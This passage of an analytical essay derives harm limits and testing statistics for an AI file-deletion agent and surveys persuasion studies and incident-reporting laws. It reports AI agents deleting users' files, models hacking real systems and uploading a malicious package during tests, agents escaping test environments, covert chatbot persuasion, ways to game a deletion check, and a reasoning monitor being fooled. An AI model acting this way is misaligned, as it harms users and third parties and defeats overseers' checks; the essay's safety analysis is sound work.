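The team counts a loss as serious if it destroys at least eight hours of work, roughly a working day. In the dry run, 10 of the 20,000 tasks, or one in 2,000, would have caused such a loss. The company sets the limit at one in 10,000 tasks, so safeguards have to prevent at least four out of five serious losses.

People may judge that rate differently depending on whether they see it per employee or for the whole company. An employee who gives the agent 500 tasks a year would lose a day's work about once in 20 years, which sounds acceptable. If 1,000 employees do the same, the company has about 50 such losses a year. Whoever approves the limit should see both figures.

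Comparing the limit with existing losses can help us judge it. If employees already lose a day's work once in ten years through their own mistakes and broken disks, an agent at the limit would increase that loss by half. The comparison doesn't settle whether the limit is acceptable, because people may tolerate the present rate only because they can't lower it.

### A check before each deletion

Software can't observe hours of lost work before they are lost, just as a robot can't observe pain. But it can look up when the system last made a restorable copy of a file and how long someone has edited the file since. For each task, it adds these times up:

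```
exposed time = sum over all files to be deleted of
               (editing time since the last restorable copy)
```

Logged editing time misses the reading and thinking behind a document. Suppose that in the timed test, 95 per cent of documents took at most four times their logged editing time to recreate. Eight hours of work then corresponds to two logged hours. The team halves this to one hour, to allow for employees and kinds of work that the test didn't include. (As with the pain thresholds, the choice of percentile decides how many cases the limit leaves unprotected.)

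If the exposed time is an hour or less, the deletion goes ahead. Otherwise the system must first copy the files and confirm that the copies open. Suppose the agent wants to delete:

- 3,000 temporary files that it created itself, which nobody has edited;
- a report with a backup from last night and 40 minutes of editing since;
- a spreadsheet with nine hours of editing and no backup.

The exposed time is 9 hours and 40 minutes, so the system blocks the deletion. Once it has copied the spreadsheet, the exposed time falls to 40 minutes and the agent may continue.

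Real accidents suggest that the limit has to apply to the whole task, since thousands of small losses can add up to a large one, and that the check has to follow junctions to the real location of the files. In August 2026, an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. A list of forbidden commands would have helped only if it also took account of what was in the folder, since deleting a temporary backup is harmless.

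The deletion of the 48,000 files took less than two minutes, as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports. At more than 460 files a second, it was too fast for a user to notice and stop. The check therefore has to come before the deletion, and it has to run in software that the agent can't change.

A simpler safeguard is to move every "deleted" file to a separate store for 30 days. This would prevent most losses without anyone having to estimate their severity, and a company should do it wherever it can. It doesn't work for private data that someone has to erase at once, or when the agent uses a tool that bypasses the store. The limit on exposed time is still useful in those cases.

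### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

The check can still fail if a backup is damaged or if a document took far longer to write than the time recorded in its log. The team therefore has to test the agent and the check together on copies of real folders.

If the true rate of serious losses is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs enough trials that an agent exactly at that rate would get through all of them no more than 5 per cent of the time:

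```
(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956
```

The number of trials needed is approximately three divided by the rate, or 30,000. If the team decides beforehand to accept one failure, it needs about 47,400 trials, and if it accepts two, about 63,000.

An agent that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, still has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74 per cent. A developer might be tempted to repeat a failed test until the agent passes. The company should count every attempt, because an agent exactly at the limit has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A pass would then no longer give 95 per cent confidence that the agent meets the limit.

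### Why the trials may not be independent

The calculation assumes that trials are independent. Identical copies of a model violate this assumption because they tend to make the same mistakes, so running the same test a thousand times mostly repeats one observation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems while Anthropic was testing them with hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration mistake gave some of them one. One incident consisted of four runs of the same exercise with Claude Opus 4.7, and the model attacked the same real target in all four.

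Suppose the company's 30,000 trials consist of 100 runs in each of 300 folders. A standard approximation gives the number of independent trials they are worth:

```
effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
```

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per folder, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same folder. ρ is 0 if those runs are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

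| Correlation within a folder | Effective trials | Rate that a test without failures can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 2,750 | Roughly 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | About 590 | Roughly 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a weak correlation makes the result more than ten times weaker. Adding new folders helps much more than adding runs in old ones, and the folders should come from different people and departments.

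The test covers only one version of the model, one operating system, and the kinds of files that the team collected. If any of these changes, the old trials are evidence about a system that the company no longer uses. An update can also cause many failures at once. Fifty serious losses a year could mean about one a week, or all fifty in one afternoon when a faulty version reaches every user.

The company should therefore keep measuring after release. Its employees give the agent 500,000 tasks a year, so it handles as many in about three weeks as it did in the test. If serious losses occurred exactly at the limit, the company would expect about four a month, and nine or more would occur by chance in only about 3 per cent of months. The team could decide in advance to suspend deletions if a month's losses reach nine. This works only if people notice and report their losses, and someone may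 not look for a missing file until a year after it was deleted.

### Who makes each choice

Several of the numbers in this derivation are value judgements, and it matters who makes them.

| Judgement | Illustrative choice | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Hours of unrecoverable work | Employees whose files are at risk |
| When a loss is serious | 8 hours | The same employees |
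| How often a serious loss is tolerable | Once in 10,000 tasks | Employees' representatives and the employer |
| How much margin to add | Cover 95% of documents, then halve the limit | The safety team, with an outside reviewer |
| How strong the evidence must be | 95% confidence | The employer, not the agent's developer |

This division suits an office tool, where the people at risk can negotiate with the people who benefit, but not an agent that can harm strangers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a November 2026 report for the state's government, which recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving this to the companies. That makes sense for harm to people who never agreed to use the product. A state agency would still need severity data to set a good numeric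 limit.

### Measuring a change of mind

Most harms are harder to count than lost work, but researchers can measure some effects on people's beliefs. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

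Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The covert result combines the effect of each exchange with how often the topic came up in normal use, so it is a more realistic measure of everyday exposure. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

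The experiment does not establish what size of shift counts as harm. If a chatbot has 100 million users, a shift of one percentage point corresponds to about a million people. Someone could also reasonably find the one-point shift from covert persuasion worse than the 21-point shift from open persuasion, because the users in the covert case didn't know that anyone was trying to persuade them. A limit on the size of the shift would not account for this difference.

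How long a shift in opinion lasts also matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. People may also change their attitudes without changing their behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom had to choose how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Neither advice from a chatbot nor advice from another person affected their choice.

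If society tolerates the persuasive effect of standard campaign advertisements, that effect could serve as a limit for an AI agent. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models already exceed it when people agree to talk to them. But people may tolerate advertisements because they know which campaign is behind them, and they wouldn't know who was behind a hidden instruction in a chatbot.

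### Incident reports as an injury register

A register of real accidents could show whether a limit works outside the laboratory. News stories about AI agents deleting files are a poor substitute, because journalists pick unusual cases and nobody knows how many tasks ended well.

The choice of denominator can change a rate enormously. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. That search missed a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, so the rate was four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. That is roughly 100 million times the rate in the wider search, because most of those transcripts gave the model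 no comparable opportunity.

Two US states have created reporting systems that could become registers. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger and lets developers amend reports as they learn more (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

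Neither system would record an ordinary lost file. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical incident:

- stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that lead to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
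- a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the loss of the television season would almost certainly not count as catastrophic under that definition. When OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

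The reports also contain too little information to derive a limit. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, New York asks for the same four items. Neither list includes a measure of severity or the number of tasks the model had performed. California's reports are exempt from its public records law, although the state must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027.

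These systems have other purposes, and a threshold this high keeps officials from receiving too many trivial reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that SB 53 should generate evidence for later policy, because governments risk acting too early on poor evidence or too late on good evidence. It adds that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The November report to the governor recommends expanding incident reporting. A useful register would also include near misses, such as the one involving Baude's lecture notes, because they show how often agents make the mistake even when a backup prevents the loss. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so the state would mainly have to change its questions.

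### Context, adaptation and gaming

Critics of measured limits can object that harm depends too much on context, since the same deleted page may be worthless to one employee and essential to another. Setting the limit on consequences instead of commands partly addresses this objection. The company can also choose stricter values for shared folders or busy periods, just as the robot standard has different values for a hand and a face. But software can use only the context it can detect, and it can't detect that a half-page note is the only record of a conversation with someone who has since died. To protect such a note, either its owner has to mark it or the system has to keep everything.

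People also change their behaviour. Employees may make more backups after reading about an accident, then approve deletions without looking after a year without one. Awareness can also make people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 political issues tested. The study selected issues on which persuasion was strong, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that brief teaching also gives some protection. The best response is to date every measurement and repeat it regularly. This is enough when habits change over years, but not when a new product changes them within weeks.

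Any proxy for harm can be gamed. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks could overwrite a file with blank text, which destroys the work without deleting anything. It could also split one large deletion across several tasks, each below the one-hour limit. The developer could make the rate of loss per task ten times lower without changing the agent, by counting each clean-up as ten tasks. The company can reduce these problems by applying the check to every change that destroys data, adding up exposed time per day, and comparing the results with the hours people actually lose. It should also avoid training the agent to pass the check. These measures work against known tricks, but an agent or a developer with enough to gain may find others.

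### Harms too rare to sample

Testing can't establish a limit for catastrophes. To show that an agent causes a loss of several thousand hours less than once in 10 million tasks, the company would need about 30 million independent trials without a failure. Its employees would take 60 years to produce that many tasks. For a disaster that kills people, even the first failure in ordinary use would be unacceptable.

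Engineers can sometimes estimate the chance of a rare event by breaking it into steps and measuring each one. A catastrophic deletion may require the agent to choose the wrong server, a check to miss the error, and the backups to be lost. If these have chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100, the combined chance is 1 in 10 million, and testing each step takes thousands of trials instead of millions. But multiplying the chances is valid only if each one is the chance of that step going wrong when the earlier steps already have. If the agent has the password to both the server and its backups, one mistake can destroy both, and the combined chance is then closer to 1 in 100,000.

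Removing the agent's access to the backups is better than making the estimate more precise. Sometimes nobody can remove the dangerous ability or list the steps, as with a kind of disaster that has never happened. Data about lost files can't supply the missing measurement then, however much of it there is, and the only option left is judgement, such as expert elicitation.

### Models that behave differently in tests

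All the trial arithmetic assumes that the agent acts the same way in the test as in ordinary use. Anthropic's investigation of the four hacking incidents gives good reason to doubt this. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

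Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

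Newer models took harmful actions in the simulated exercise about 30 per cent of the time, down from 80, but they did better only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result means for real systems. The test might overstate the danger, because a model that treats it as a game could be more careful with real files, or understate it, because a model that suspects someone is watching could be less careful later. A safety margin can't correct for this, because nobody knows the direction or size of the error.

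The company can make its tests more realistic and release the agent to a few employees first, with every file backed up. It can also rely more on safeguards that work whether or not the agent treats its environment as real. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The check on exposed time uses only the files, not the agent's explanation, so it works the same way in either case.

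This reply works for deleted files because a simple program can recognise and stop the dangerous action, but no such program can tell whether a piece of advice is manipulative or a line of research is sabotage. For those harms, a developer has to rely on how the model behaves in tests, and Anthropic describes building tests that represent behaviour in ordinary use as an open research problem.
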